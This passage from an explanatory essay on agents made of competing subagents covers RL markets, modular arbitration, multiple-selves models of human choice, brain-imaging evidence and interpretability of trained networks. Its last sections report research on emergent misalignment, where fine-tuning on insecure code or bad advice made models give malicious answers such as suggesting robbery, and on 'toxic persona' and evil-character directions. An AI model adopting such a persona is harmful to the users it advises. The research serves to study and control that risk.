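In the Vickrey version, with and without duplicates, the bids came close to the true values, but the subagent for moving left outbid the one for moving right. In the other two versions, bids fell almost to 0 when the duplicates were removed. Bucket-brigade subagents without close rivals had no reason to bid more, and in the credit-conserving version each seller received only the losing bid, so prices shrank with every step back from the goal. With duplicates, both versions passed the reward back along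 the row, and the credit-conserving one had the most accurate bids and learned fastest. No society without duplicates found the best policy.

A third task shows that honest bidding isn't enough if the payments are wrong. The agent moves between two rooms, A and B. In A, one subagent can move the agent to B for a reward of 0.5, and another can keep it in A for 0.3. In B, the second subagent can move the agent back to A for 0.5, while the first would lead it into a trap with endless losses. The agent does best by going back and forth, earning 0.5 each time.

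Under credit-conserving payments without duplicates, the agent stays in A. The first subagent bids 0 in B because of the trap, so whichever subagent moves the agent to B sells that room for the second-highest bid, which is 0. Moving to B is therefore worth only the immediate 0.5. The subagent that stays in A collects 0.3 and then sells the room to itself for the second-highest bid of 0.5. Ignoring discounting, staying is worth 0.8 to that subagent, so it wins every auction and the agent earns 0.3 a move. With duplicates, two subagents compete to make the profitable move back to A, which corrects the price of B. In the experiment, the society with duplicates earned more.

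### Changing the goal

Chang and colleagues also compared their society with a single learner when the task changed. The agent had to open a red door and then reach a green square in the next room. It had three ready-made skills: opening the door, reaching the green square and reaching a blue one. After training, the researchers moved the reward from the green square to the blue one.

The society learned the original task faster than a single learner that chose among the same three skills, and it adapted to the new goal significantly faster. A single learner that had to choose every basic movement never solved even the original task. When the goal moved, the society also changed fewer of its networks' parameters, and by smaller amounts. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because each subagent learns from its own transactions. The subagent for opening the door can keep its old bid as long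 as a subagent in the next room will pay as much as before.

The paper presents this explanation as a hypothesis, and the results are averages over only three runs. The society also had both a market and a separate bidding network for each skill, while the single learner had neither. Testing a single learner with a separate network for each skill, trained on the total reward in the usual way, would show whether the market contributes anything beyond the separate networks.

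The largest test used images of handwritten digits. The researchers rotated each digit 60 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise, then shifted it up, down, left or right. Each subagent could apply one rotation or shift, and the society received a reward of 1 if a fixed classifier recognised the digit afterwards. Its average reward was 0.933. The bidding therefore worked with complex inputs, although the society had only six kinds of action.

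### Subagents with rewards of their own

In these markets, every subagent has the same aim, to earn money, and competition determines which is best at it. Modular reinforcement learning instead gives the subagents different aims. In 2003, Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars proposed Q-decomposition, in which each subagent has its own reward and learns its own Q-value for each action. The subagents report these values to an arbitrator, which adds them up for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

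One advantage of dividing an agent into subagents is that each has less to learn. Simpkins and Isbell (2019) illustrate this in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated bunny that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A single learner has to consider every combination of positions for the bunny, the food and the wolf, which makes 25³ = 15,625. A subagent that ignores either the wolf or the food has to consider only 25² = 625.

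Adding up values works only if the subagents predict what the whole agent will do. Suppose a person can stay at home or go into town, where she must choose between the cinema and a football match. One subagent values the cinema at 10 and football at 0, and the other values them the other way round. Both value staying at home at 6. The cinema and football each total 10, and she always breaks the tie by going to the cinema. If each subagent wrongly expects to get its favourite, both value going into town at 10. Town then totals 20 and home totals 12, so she goes into town, even though the cinema is worth only 10 in total.

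| | Film subagent | Football subagent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Go into town, if each expects to get its way | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Go into town, as it turns out | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If each subagent assumes that it will control all later choices, both report 10 for going into town and the person sets off. If the subagents instead learn from what happens after she gets there, the football subagent reports 0 and she stays at home.

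The two cases correspond to two standard learning rules. Q-learning updates the value of an action as if the learner would always choose the action it values most highly afterwards. Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually takes next. Russell and Zimdars showed that Sarsa subagents lead to the best policy for the sum of their rewards, whereas Q-learning subagents can lead to a worse one.

### When the rewards have no common scale

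The arbitrator also needs the subagents' rewards to be on the same scale. The wolf subagent gets 0.1 for each step the bunny avoids the wolf and loses 1 if the bunny is caught, while the food subagent gets 1 for a meal and loses 0.1 for each step without one. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied all of the wolf subagent's rewards by 10, its reports outweighed the food subagent's and the bunny settled at a lower score.

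This matters to programmers who want to combine subagents written by different people, each with a scale of their own. Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas proved in 2006 that no arbitrator can solve the problem in full. As Simpkins and Isbell summarise the result, a good arbitrator should

- work with any set of subagents
- choose an action that all of them prefer
- compare two actions without regard to what else is available
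- ignore the scale of each subagent's values
- not always follow the same subagent

If there are three or more actions, no arbitrator meets all five conditions. The proof treats the subagents as voters and extends Arrow's theorem to them.

Each obvious fix violates one of the conditions. We could rescale every subagent's values to run from 0 to 1, but then adding a very bad action can change the choice between two good ones, as frog's legs did for the restaurant customer. We could also multiply the values instead of adding them, as in Nash's solution, which needs no common scale. But multiplication makes sense only if all values are positive, and a subagent that predicts meeting the wolf may output a negative one.

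Simpkins and Isbell gave up the last condition. Their arbitrator, Arbi-Q, is itself a learner with its own reward. It chooses which subagent to follow in each situation rather than choosing an action directly, and it learns to follow the wolf subagent when the wolf is near and the food subagent otherwise. Multiplying a subagent's rewards by 10 doesn't change which action that subagent ranks highest, so it doesn't affect the arbitrator. In the experiment, Arbi-Q scored about as well as the adding arbitrator when the reward scales matched, and it did equally well when they differed.

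The comparison favoured Arbi-Q in one respect, because the researchers rewarded its arbitrator with the same score they used to judge the results. The design also leaves whoever writes the arbitrator's reward to decide how to weigh the subagents' aims against each other. In this example, a meal is worth 1, a safe step without food 0.5 and being caught 0, and those three numbers determine how the bunny trades food against danger. The two subagents still have their own aims, but they advise a third agent, the arbitrator, whose aims prevail.

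### One learner against four

The bunny experiments compared ways to combine subagents. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested whether using subagents is better than using a single learner. Their agent must keep four internal levels, like blood sugar or body water, close to a target of 5. All four start at 0.5 and fall by 0.004 with every step. Each of four resources is concentrated in a different corner of a grid, so an agent that stays where one resource is plentiful lets the other levels drop. The agent sees only the nearest squares and its own four levels, and it must learn within a single life of 30,000 steps.

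The single learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Its reward was the fall in a combined measure of all four deficits. The composite agent had four such networks, each with a reward that depended on only one level, and an arbitrator that added up their values. Every network received the same information. The researchers gave each of the four networks fewer units than the single learner had, so that both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. They used the discount factor that suited the single learner best for both agents.

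A learner must sometimes try actions that don't look best, or it will never discover better ones. Both agents did this by acting at random some of the time. The single learner did better the longer its early period of exploration lasted, in tests ranging from 1 step to 10,000. The composite agent hardly needed such a period. When it acted at random only 1% of the time from the start, it did at least as well as the best single learners.

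Dulberg and colleagues attribute this to conflict between the subagents. When the water subagent wins, the agent goes to places the food subagent would not have chosen, where the food subagent may learn something useful. So when one subagent exploits what it knows, the others explore.

Halfway through another set of runs, the researchers fixed one of the levels at 20, far outside any value the agents had encountered. This badly disturbed the single learner's other three levels, which didn't clearly recover, while the composite agent kept its other three stable.

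Part of this difference may come from the reward formulas. If d₁ to d₄ are the distances of the four levels from their targets, the single learner's measure was √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴), while each subagent's was the square of its own distance. Suppose one level is 1 below its target and two others are on target. Before the disturbance, with the fourth level also on target, correcting the low level would have earned the single learner 1. With the fourth level stuck 15 above its target, the same correction earns it √(15⁴ + 1) − √(15⁴), or about 0.002, while the subagent responsible for the low level still earns 1. The disturbance therefore left the single learner with almost no reward to learn from. Giving the single learner the sum of the four squares instead would test whether having separate learners is what protects the composite agent.

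The four subagents used Q-learning, so each learned as if it would control every later action. Russell and Zimdars's result suggests that this should have caused problems, but it probably did little harm here because the discount factor was only 0.5, so a reward ten steps away counted about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. Subagents that looked further ahead might have misled the arbitrator more.

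*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the full study that followed, tested such agents in various environments. The composite agents again explored without being told to and coped better when the environment changed. They also kept meeting their needs as the number of needs grew. The researchers attribute the last two advantages to the exploration that arises from conflict and to separate networks representing the task more efficiently.

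The researchers suggest that the advantages of separate learners may also explain why people have long described themselves as having several selves. The simulations suggest why evolution might have favoured separate learners, but other designs might explore just as well. The four subagents also do not struggle as a tired worker does. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes them as competing when the agent selects an action, but each only reports what it has learned to expect and cannot exaggerate, bargain or refuse.

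Several learners can also be useful when they all have the same aim. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) discusses agents that keep different policies and activate or weight them selectively, which helps them learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. In one method, the learners differ because they train on different samples of the agent's experience. An agent's ability to cope with change therefore does not by itself show that its learners have different aims. Testing four learners that all received the combined reward would show how much of the composite agent's advantage comes from the separate needs.

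### Recognising a composite agent from its mistakes

The best of these composite agents either add up values learned with Sarsa or hold auctions in which every subagent bids honestly. Once they have finished learning, they make the same choices as an ideal single learner, so their choices don't reveal the subagents, just as the choices of a household with fixed bargaining weights don't reveal its separate members.

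An agent's behaviour can reveal its subagents when the arrangement between them works badly. The person whose subagents each expect to get their way in town would choose home over the cinema, because home scores 12 and the cinema 10. Yet when the choice is between home and town, she goes into town and ends up at the cinema. A single agent with stable preferences would not choose this way if it knew the trip would end at the cinema. A single agent whose tastes changed on the way into town might, so the pattern is evidence of subagents but not proof.

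Examining the subagents gives a clearer answer. If the engineer stops the football subagent from reporting, the total for going into town falls from 20 to 10 and the total for staying at home falls from 12 to 6, so the person still goes. If she instead makes the football subagent learn from what happens in town, the person stays at home.

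## Evidence from human choice and the brain

People often abandon plans without learning anything new. Someone decides on Monday to work on Friday evening, but watches television when Friday comes. Conflict between subagents could explain this, but so could a single agent whose preferences change as Friday approaches. Researchers have looked for evidence in choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, in brain scans, and in people's willingness to restrict their own options.

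### How consistent subagents become inconsistent together

An agent with a constant discount factor never reverses its preference between two dated rewards, because each extra day of waiting multiplies the value of both by the same number.

Suppose a person has an impatient subagent with a discount factor of 0.5 and a patient one with a discount factor of 0.9, and she averages their valuations:

| Days ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
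|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient subagent's weight | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Patient subagent's weight | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Average | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Average as a share of the previous day's | – | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The shares in the last row rise towards 0.9. The impatient subagent gives almost no weight to distant days, so the patient one determines how the person compares them. She is therefore impatient only about the near future.

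If she can have a treat worth 10 today or one worth 14 tomorrow, she takes the treat today, because 14 × 0.70 = 9.8 is less than 10. If both treats are a day further away, she prefers to wait for the larger one, because 14 × 0.53 = 7.42 is more than 10 × 0.70 = 7. When the next day comes, she switches to the earlier treat, even though the impatient subagent always prefers the earlier treat and the patient one always prefers the later one.

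The reversal happens because she gives the subagents equal weight again each morning. If she stuck to the original calculation, the subagents' weights after one day would be in the ratio of 0.5 to 0.9, or 36% to 64%. The later treat would then be worth 10.6 to her, and she would wait for it as planned. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes time consistency, where the best plan at one date remains the best later, from time invariance, where preferences stay the same when all the dates move by the same amount. A coalition that sticks to its original calculation is time consistent but not time invariant, because it becomes more patient over time.

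Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, study groups whose members share everything they consume and discount the future at different constant rates. They prove that if such a group has a smooth utility function that respects its members' unanimous preferences and ranks any two streams of consumption the same way regardless of when the streams begin, the group must use one member's discount factor and ignore everyone who has a different one.

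A compromise between the two discount factors fails because it can make the person refuse an offer that both subagents want. Suppose she uses a single factor of 0.7 and is offered 48 units of enjoyment today, a loss of 140 tomorrow and a gain of 100 the day after. The impatient subagent, with a factor of 0.5, values the offer at 48 − 0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = 3. The patient one, with a factor of 0.9, values it at 48 − 0.9 × 140 + 0.81 × 100, which is also 3. With a factor of 0.7, the offer is worth 48 − 98 + 49 = −1, so she would refuse it.

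The theorem shows that a person made up of such subagents would look inconsistent, but an inconsistent person need not be made up of subagents, because a single agent could have the average weights in the table. Jackson and Yariv also show that a group whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Many psychologists use a curve of this shape, called a hyperbola, to describe how individuals discount future rewards.

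Uncertainty can produce the same weights. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a promised treat has a 50% or a 90% chance of surviving each day's wait. If asked today about several future dates, she would answer like the person with two subagents. But she will keep to her plan, because if the treat is still on offer tomorrow, she has evidence that waiting is safer than she thought. To tell the two people apart, an experimenter has to ask again when one of those dates arrives.

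### People who choose for a group

Jackson and Yariv tested how people combine different rates of discounting. In their experiment, 60 participants made 38 choices that determined payments to groups of three. Token colours represented dates, and the rate at which tokens turned into cash set each member's discount factor. In one choice, an early reward paid 105 cents each to a member with a factor of 0.2 and another with 0.9. A later reward paid them 32 and 144 cents, which was less in total. When both rewards moved back one period, the early one paid 21 and 95 cents and the later one paid 6 and 130, so the later reward paid more in total.

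Three quarters of the participants were biased towards the present, and only one participant was fully consistent. About a third chose as if they cared only about the total payment, while the rest also disliked inequality. Nobody waited for anything, so the experiment measures how people weigh other people's interests. It supports the theorem's account of groups, but it doesn't show that a person who chooses for herself combines several subagents in the same way.

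The theorem also implies that if a researcher pools the choices of many consistent people who discount at different rates, the pooled data will show a bias towards the present that none of them has. Jackson and Yariv report that many individuals do appear consistent in simple laboratory choices.

In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) studied workers who each divided thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days in advance and again when the work was about to begin. They were far more biased towards the present when the consequence was certain than when it was risky. Averaging two subagents' discount factors can't explain this, because if a reward has only a 50% chance of arriving, both subagents halve its value and the average discounts the future exactly as before.

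### Planners and doers

When a model averages two subagents, both influence every decision. Other models give them different jobs. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) describes a person as an organisation with one planner and a separate doer for each period. Each doer controls spending in its period and cares only about its own enjoyment, so January's doer would borrow against the whole year's income and spend it. The planner cares about the whole year but can't spend anything.

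The planner can influence a doer through rules or guilt. A rule such as "never borrow" leaves the doer's enjoyment intact but can't adapt to surprises. Guilt lets the doer respond to circumstances, but it reduces the doer's enjoyment of everything the doer buys. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who has hired a loan officer and can either make the officer follow a scoring formula or allow discretion and provide incentives to use it well.

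*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) gives a more general version. A patient long-run self faces a series of short-run selves, who each act once and care only about the present. The long-run self can change what a short-run self wants, but doing so reduces the utility of both. In the simplest case, the reduction is proportional to the enjoyment that the short-run self gives up.

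Suppose a person gets a total value of 10 from eating a dessert, all of it immediate, and 12 from skipping it, all of it in the future. If self-control subtracts half of the enjoyment given up, skipping the dessert is worth 12 − 5 = 7, so she eats it. Locking it away beforehand would have given her the full 12, so she would pay up to 2 for a lock, provided that she could buy it when no dessert was in sight.

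The model also explains why people give in to temptation more easily when they have a lot on their minds. Fudenberg and Levine suggest that each additional bit of self-control takes more effort than the last, so a demanding mental task makes it harder to resist a cake. If so, adding a tempting dish to a menu can change the choice between two other dishes, as frog's legs did for the restaurant customer.

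Fudenberg and Levine's model can also be written without two selves. They prove that the game between the long-run self and the short-run selves always has the same outcome as a single agent maximising its utility minus the cost of self-control. They say the model can equally well describe one self with two interacting subsystems.

The number of short-run selves is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how the modeller divides up time. *Timing and Self‐Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) found that the standard version of the model is too sensitive to this division. Its predictions can change if the modeller inserts periods in which nothing happens. Fudenberg and Levine fixed the problem by letting the short-run self care a little about the future, which makes it less distinct from the long-run self.

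### Selves that bargain across time

In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (2012), the psychiatrist George Ainslie models a person without a planner, as a succession of selves who all want the same things but each favour rewards close to their own time. Tonight's self wants to get drunk but wants later selves to stay sober. If tonight's self drinks, later selves will have less reason to believe that sobriety will last, and so less reason to abstain. Ainslie compares this to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which one defection makes others more likely because it destroys confidence, even though no self wishes to retaliate.

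The argument depends on the shape of the discount curve. Suppose a reward's value is its size divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives. A reward of 4 today beats one of 10 in two days, which is worth 10/3 = 3.33. Now suppose the person faces the same choice today, in a week and in two weeks, and treats all three as a single decision. The earlier rewards total 4 + 4/8 + 4/15 = 4.77 and the later ones 10/3 + 10/10 + 10/17 = 4.92, so she now prefers to wait. With a constant discount factor, grouping the choices would make no difference, because each later pair of rewards would be a scaled-down copy of today's.

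According to Ainslie, in a 2001 experiment by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello, far more students chose the larger, later sums of money when they had to make five choices at once than when they expected to make them one at a time. Rats also waited more often for a larger amount of sugar water when one choice covered the next three trials.

These results fit Ainslie's theory, but they also fit a model that averages the valuations of two subagents, one with a daily discount factor of 0.5 and the other with 0.9. The person who took 10 today over 14 tomorrow would wait if she had to make a single choice that applied both today and tomorrow, because the later treats would be worth 9.8 + 7.42 = 17.22 in total and the earlier ones 10 + 7 = 17.

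Ainslie's account makes the more distinctive prediction that someone who comes to see today's choice as a test case for later ones will become more patient, even though she can still choose differently next time. In the planner-and-doer and dual-self models, this thought has no effect by itself, because it changes neither the rewards nor the cost of self-control. Kirby and Guastello told a third group of students that their current choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. These students were more patient than those who heard nothing and less patient than those who had to decide everything at once. Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues later found that the same suggestion made smokers more patient.

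Ainslie acknowledges that the evidence is thin, and the students may have taken the suggestion as a hint about what the experimenters considered sensible. The mechanism is clearer in a thought experiment where an angel tells a smoker who wants to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She then has no reason to refuse today's cigarette. She also has no reason to refuse it if the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today. Abstaining today seems worthwhile only if it might affect what she expects of herself.

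But that expectation doesn't have to involve a bargain. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (Wang and Monterosso, 2025) describes the same effect as a change in how one person frames a decision. If she sees a cigarette as a sign of what kind of person she is, she has another reason to refuse it. The experiments therefore favour Ainslie's mechanism over a planner who only imposes costs, but they don't show that the earlier and later selves are separate agents.

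### One valuation system or two

Brain imaging seemed to offer a way to observe the subagents directly. In 2004, Samuel McClure and colleagues used functional MRI, which estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen, to scan 14 people while they chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. The striatum, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex were more active when one of the rewards was immediate. Regions at the side of the frontal lobe and in the parietal lobe were active whatever the delay. McClure and colleagues concluded that one system values immediate rewards and another values rewards at any delay.

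In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested that conclusion with 10 participants. Each repeatedly chose between $20 now and a larger sum later. The researchers used the choices to estimate how quickly each participant discounted delayed money, and then looked for brain activity that rose and fell with the value of the delayed sum to that participant. They found it in the three regions that McClure and colleagues had associated with immediate rewards. If these regions responded only to immediate rewards, their activity should not have tracked the value of later ones so closely. They may respond more strongly to immediate rewards because people value those rewards more.

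Both samples were very small, but Lakhani, Souther and colleagues (2026), including Kable, have since combined 80 studies with 3,235 participants in *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting*. Activity in the three valuation regions reliably correlated with the value of delayed rewards. The frontal and parietal regions were reliably active during the task in general and when the choice was difficult. But comparing patient with impulsive choices didn't reliably reveal the pattern that two competing systems should produce, even though 24 studies had looked for regions more active in patient choices and 14 for regions more active in impulsive ones.

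An earlier meta-analysis, *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, found consistent activity during impulsive choices, but mostly in regions that also track value. It found no consistent pattern for patient choices. The two analyses differ on impulsive choices, but neither found a region that reliably becomes more active when people choose to wait.

This counts against the idea that one set of regions wants rewards now while a rival set wants them later, but it doesn't rule out subagents. In 2007, McClure and colleagues revised their model so that a steep and a shallow discount curve add up to a person's overall valuation, much like the average of 0.5 and 0.9. A region that tracked this sum would look exactly like Kable and Glimcher's single valuation system, even if two processes contributed to it. The scans also don't establish that people calculate discounted values. *Neural reward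 system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* points out that earlier studies hadn't checked whether other models of choice explained the same activity better.

Interventions provide stronger evidence than scans. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* used magnetic stimulation to interfere with a region near the back of the brain, and concluded that it helps people wait by focusing attention on future outcomes. This region could belong to a patient subagent, but it could also supply information about future outcomes to a single valuation system. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to test whether the region favours waiting even when waiting brings no benefit.

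Many neuroscientists divide the brain's work by function instead. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* describes a model with separate systems for perceiving the options, remembering relevant gains, working out values, comparing them and producing a movement. These systems are closer to Minsky's modules than to subagents, because none of them has an aim that the others oppose.

### Paying to have fewer options

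People often choose to give up an option, although in standard economic theory nobody gains by doing so, because they could keep the option and not use it. Shefrin and Thaler's favourite example is the Christmas club, a savings account for holiday spending. For many years these accounts paid no interest, but they remained popular because they helped customers avoid spending the money. Ainslie reports that animals do something similar, pecking a key whose only effect is to prevent them from later choosing a smaller, immediate portion of food over a larger, delayed one.

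Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin measured the demand for such restrictions in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank in the Philippines and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a new savings account. Clients couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, and the account paid no more interest than an ordinary one. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28%) opened an account. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients assigned to receive the offer than in the control group. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to accept.

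The random assignment shows that the offer increased saving, but clients' reasons for accepting it are less certain. Some probably expected to be tempted, while others may have wanted to keep the money from relatives, in which case the conflict was between people. A client who refused the account could still have had an inner conflict, since she might have needed the money for emergencies or failed to foresee that she would be tempted. Ericson and Laibson (2018) add in *Intertemporal Choice* that people can give priority to the present without wanting to bind themselves.

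Even when the conflict is internal, the wish for a lock doesn't show how many parties are involved. In the dual-self model, the person with the dessert would pay up to 2 for a lock, because it raises the value she gets from 10 to 12. She would pay the same if she were a series of selves and today's self expected tomorrow's to eat the dessert. So would a single agent who finds it unpleasant to resist food, because under Fudenberg and Levine's theorem that agent has the same utilities as the two selves combined.

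Someone who is sure that she would resist the dessert might still buy the lock. If resisting lowered her payoff by only a tenth of the enjoyment given up, she would skip the dessert without a lock and get 12 − 1 = 11, so she would pay up to 1 for a lock that spared her the struggle. Her purchase would be evidence that resisting lowers her payoff. A model of successive selves without this loss can't explain the purchase, but the loss could still fall on a single agent.

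Ainslie doubts that the number of parties is fixed. Someone who wants good relationships may have to restrain her desire for revenge on a rival. But that desire may have to restrain an urge to act too soon, and that urge may have to overcome a moment of panic. The same desire is a doer in one conflict and a planner in another, so the number of subagents depends on which conflicts the investigator studies.

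## What has been found inside trained neural networks

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial neural network, meaning every number its units produce as it processes an input. They can also change a single activation and rerun the network from the same state, which nobody can do with a brain. This lets them test whether altering one suspected subagent leaves the others intact.

### The cheese and the corner

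Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves through simulated mazes. One of the researchers, Alex Turner, helped originate shard theory. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner instead.

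The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes diverged. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances, including how far the cheese was from the fork, was right 82.4% of the time. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. They concluded that the network had several goals and that the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued.

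A single agent would behave in much the same way if it placed a fixed value on the corner and valued the cheese less the further away it was. Mini and colleagues therefore examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. In 11 of these channels, activations were high at the position of the cheese.

The researchers tested what the channels did by replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore influence the network mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

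The researchers could also redirect the network by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. This often sent the network past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze, but it worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

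These edits changed the destination, and the network could still find its way there. But the 11 channels resemble a map with the cheese marked on it. Both a cheese-seeking subagent and a single planner that weighed the cheese against the corner would use such a map, so the channels don't show which one the network contains. The researchers found channels for only one of the two goals. Stronger evidence for two subagents would be a separate corner-seeking mechanism that kept working when the cheese channels were inactive. The cheese mechanism would also have to pass the causal test for agents by adapting when reaching the cheese no longer achieved anything.

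### Directions that track a character

Researchers have since made similar edits to language models, where the most likely subagents are the personas a model can adopt. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, the model suggested a bank robbery when asked for ways to make money quickly.

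Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to describe GPT-4o's activations as combinations of a few patterns from a set of 2.1 million. Each pattern corresponds to a direction, a list of numbers that researchers can add to the activations or subtract from them. The team compared the patterns before and after the harmful training, then added the directions for the 1,000 most promising patterns to the original model's activations, one at a time. Ten stood out for causing misaligned answers.

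The strongest of the ten responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The toxic persona was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the researchers' behavioural test found no misaligned answers. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

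*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found comparable patterns in four open-weight models. Adding a single pattern to an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for the patterns' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from such texts, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Those characters do other bad things too, so the model also starts to misbehave in other ways. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this idea to ordinary assistants, treating each as one more character that training has selected and refined. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction associated with the assistant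 character and finds that some natural conversations make a model drift away from that character.

The patterns might instead represent kinds of text. Wang and colleagues' ten patterns include ones for sarcasm, scathing reviews and first-person narrative, and many stay active over long stretches of a document. Making a model write satire could therefore produce terrible advice without any part of the model having harm as a goal. The patterns also have different effects. The toxic persona pattern led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, whereas a satire pattern increased factual errors. A model that seems to contain one evil character may therefore have several traits that researchers can adjust separately.

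In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders, and even causal analyses, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Wang and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss, because steering a model along the direction they found can increase or reduce misalignment, and the same direction distinguishes the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

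### A trait or a subagent

Researchers can also extract a direction for a trait they have chosen in advance. In a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, they prompt a model to display the trait in some answers and avoid it in others, then compute

persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Adding a multiple of this vector while the model writes usually strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests that subtracting the vector could help undo unwanted effects of training.

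*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the method to 53 traits in two models. Traits that the models already displayed, such as empathy and resourcefulness, barely changed. Sycophancy and exaggeration were among those that changed most. One model refused to write the examples needed to extract a vector for evil, but a vector from a fine-tuned version of that model worked on the original. So a trait can be present even if the standard method fails to find it.

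Zeng and colleagues also added vectors for 171 pairs of traits to one of the models. Sometimes neither trait came through properly, but only when the model normally displayed neither. This could look like two subagents interfering with each other, but it could equally happen because two large additions push the activations outside the range in which the network works well.

The method produces vectors for humour and talkativeness as readily as for evil, so a vector alone is weak evidence of a subagent. A subagent with an aim should rank outcomes and pursue the ones it prefers by different means as circumstances change, but a model can be talkative about any topic without preferring one outcome to another.

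In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether personas have preferences of their own. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks at a time and estimated each task's utility from the choices. They then trained a probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict these utilities. On tasks left out of training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the estimated utilities.

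The probe's weights also define a direction. The researchers added it to the activations for the words describing one task and subtracted it from those for the other. As they varied the strength from one extreme to the other, the chance that the model chose the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction had no effect.

They then prompted Gemma to play an evil character, whose preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the normal assistant's. If the probe had learned only what the assistant liked, its predictions should have been similarly wrong about the evil character. Instead, they had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil character's preferences. The table shows how much higher the probe rated harmful tasks than harmless ones, and compares it with a second probe that used only a separate model's encoding of the text:

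| | Normal assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the encoded text | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Only the first probe's rating changed sign, so the wording of the conversation probably doesn't explain the reversal. The assistant's direction also controlled the choices of six other personas almost as strongly as it controlled the assistant's choices.

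Gemma's personas therefore seem to share part of a system for ranking options, and the role determines which options rank highly. This is closer to the Stoics' single reason, which turns one way and then another, than to Plato's separate parts of the soul. But the prompts activated one persona at a time, and the members of a coalition have to influence the same decision. To find a coalition, researchers would have to identify a choice during which two rankings were active at once, then change one without changing the other.

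The results differed for a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. A probe predicted its choices well, but adding the direction didn't control them. A probe trained on the normal assistant also barely predicted the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, and vice versa. Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models may keep their personas' preferences more separate. They also found no clear sign of a single set of preferences behind all the personas. Anthropic, which developed the persona selection model, also leaves open whether training gives a model any agency beyond that of the characters it plays.

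### Whether strengthening one persona strengthens its opposite

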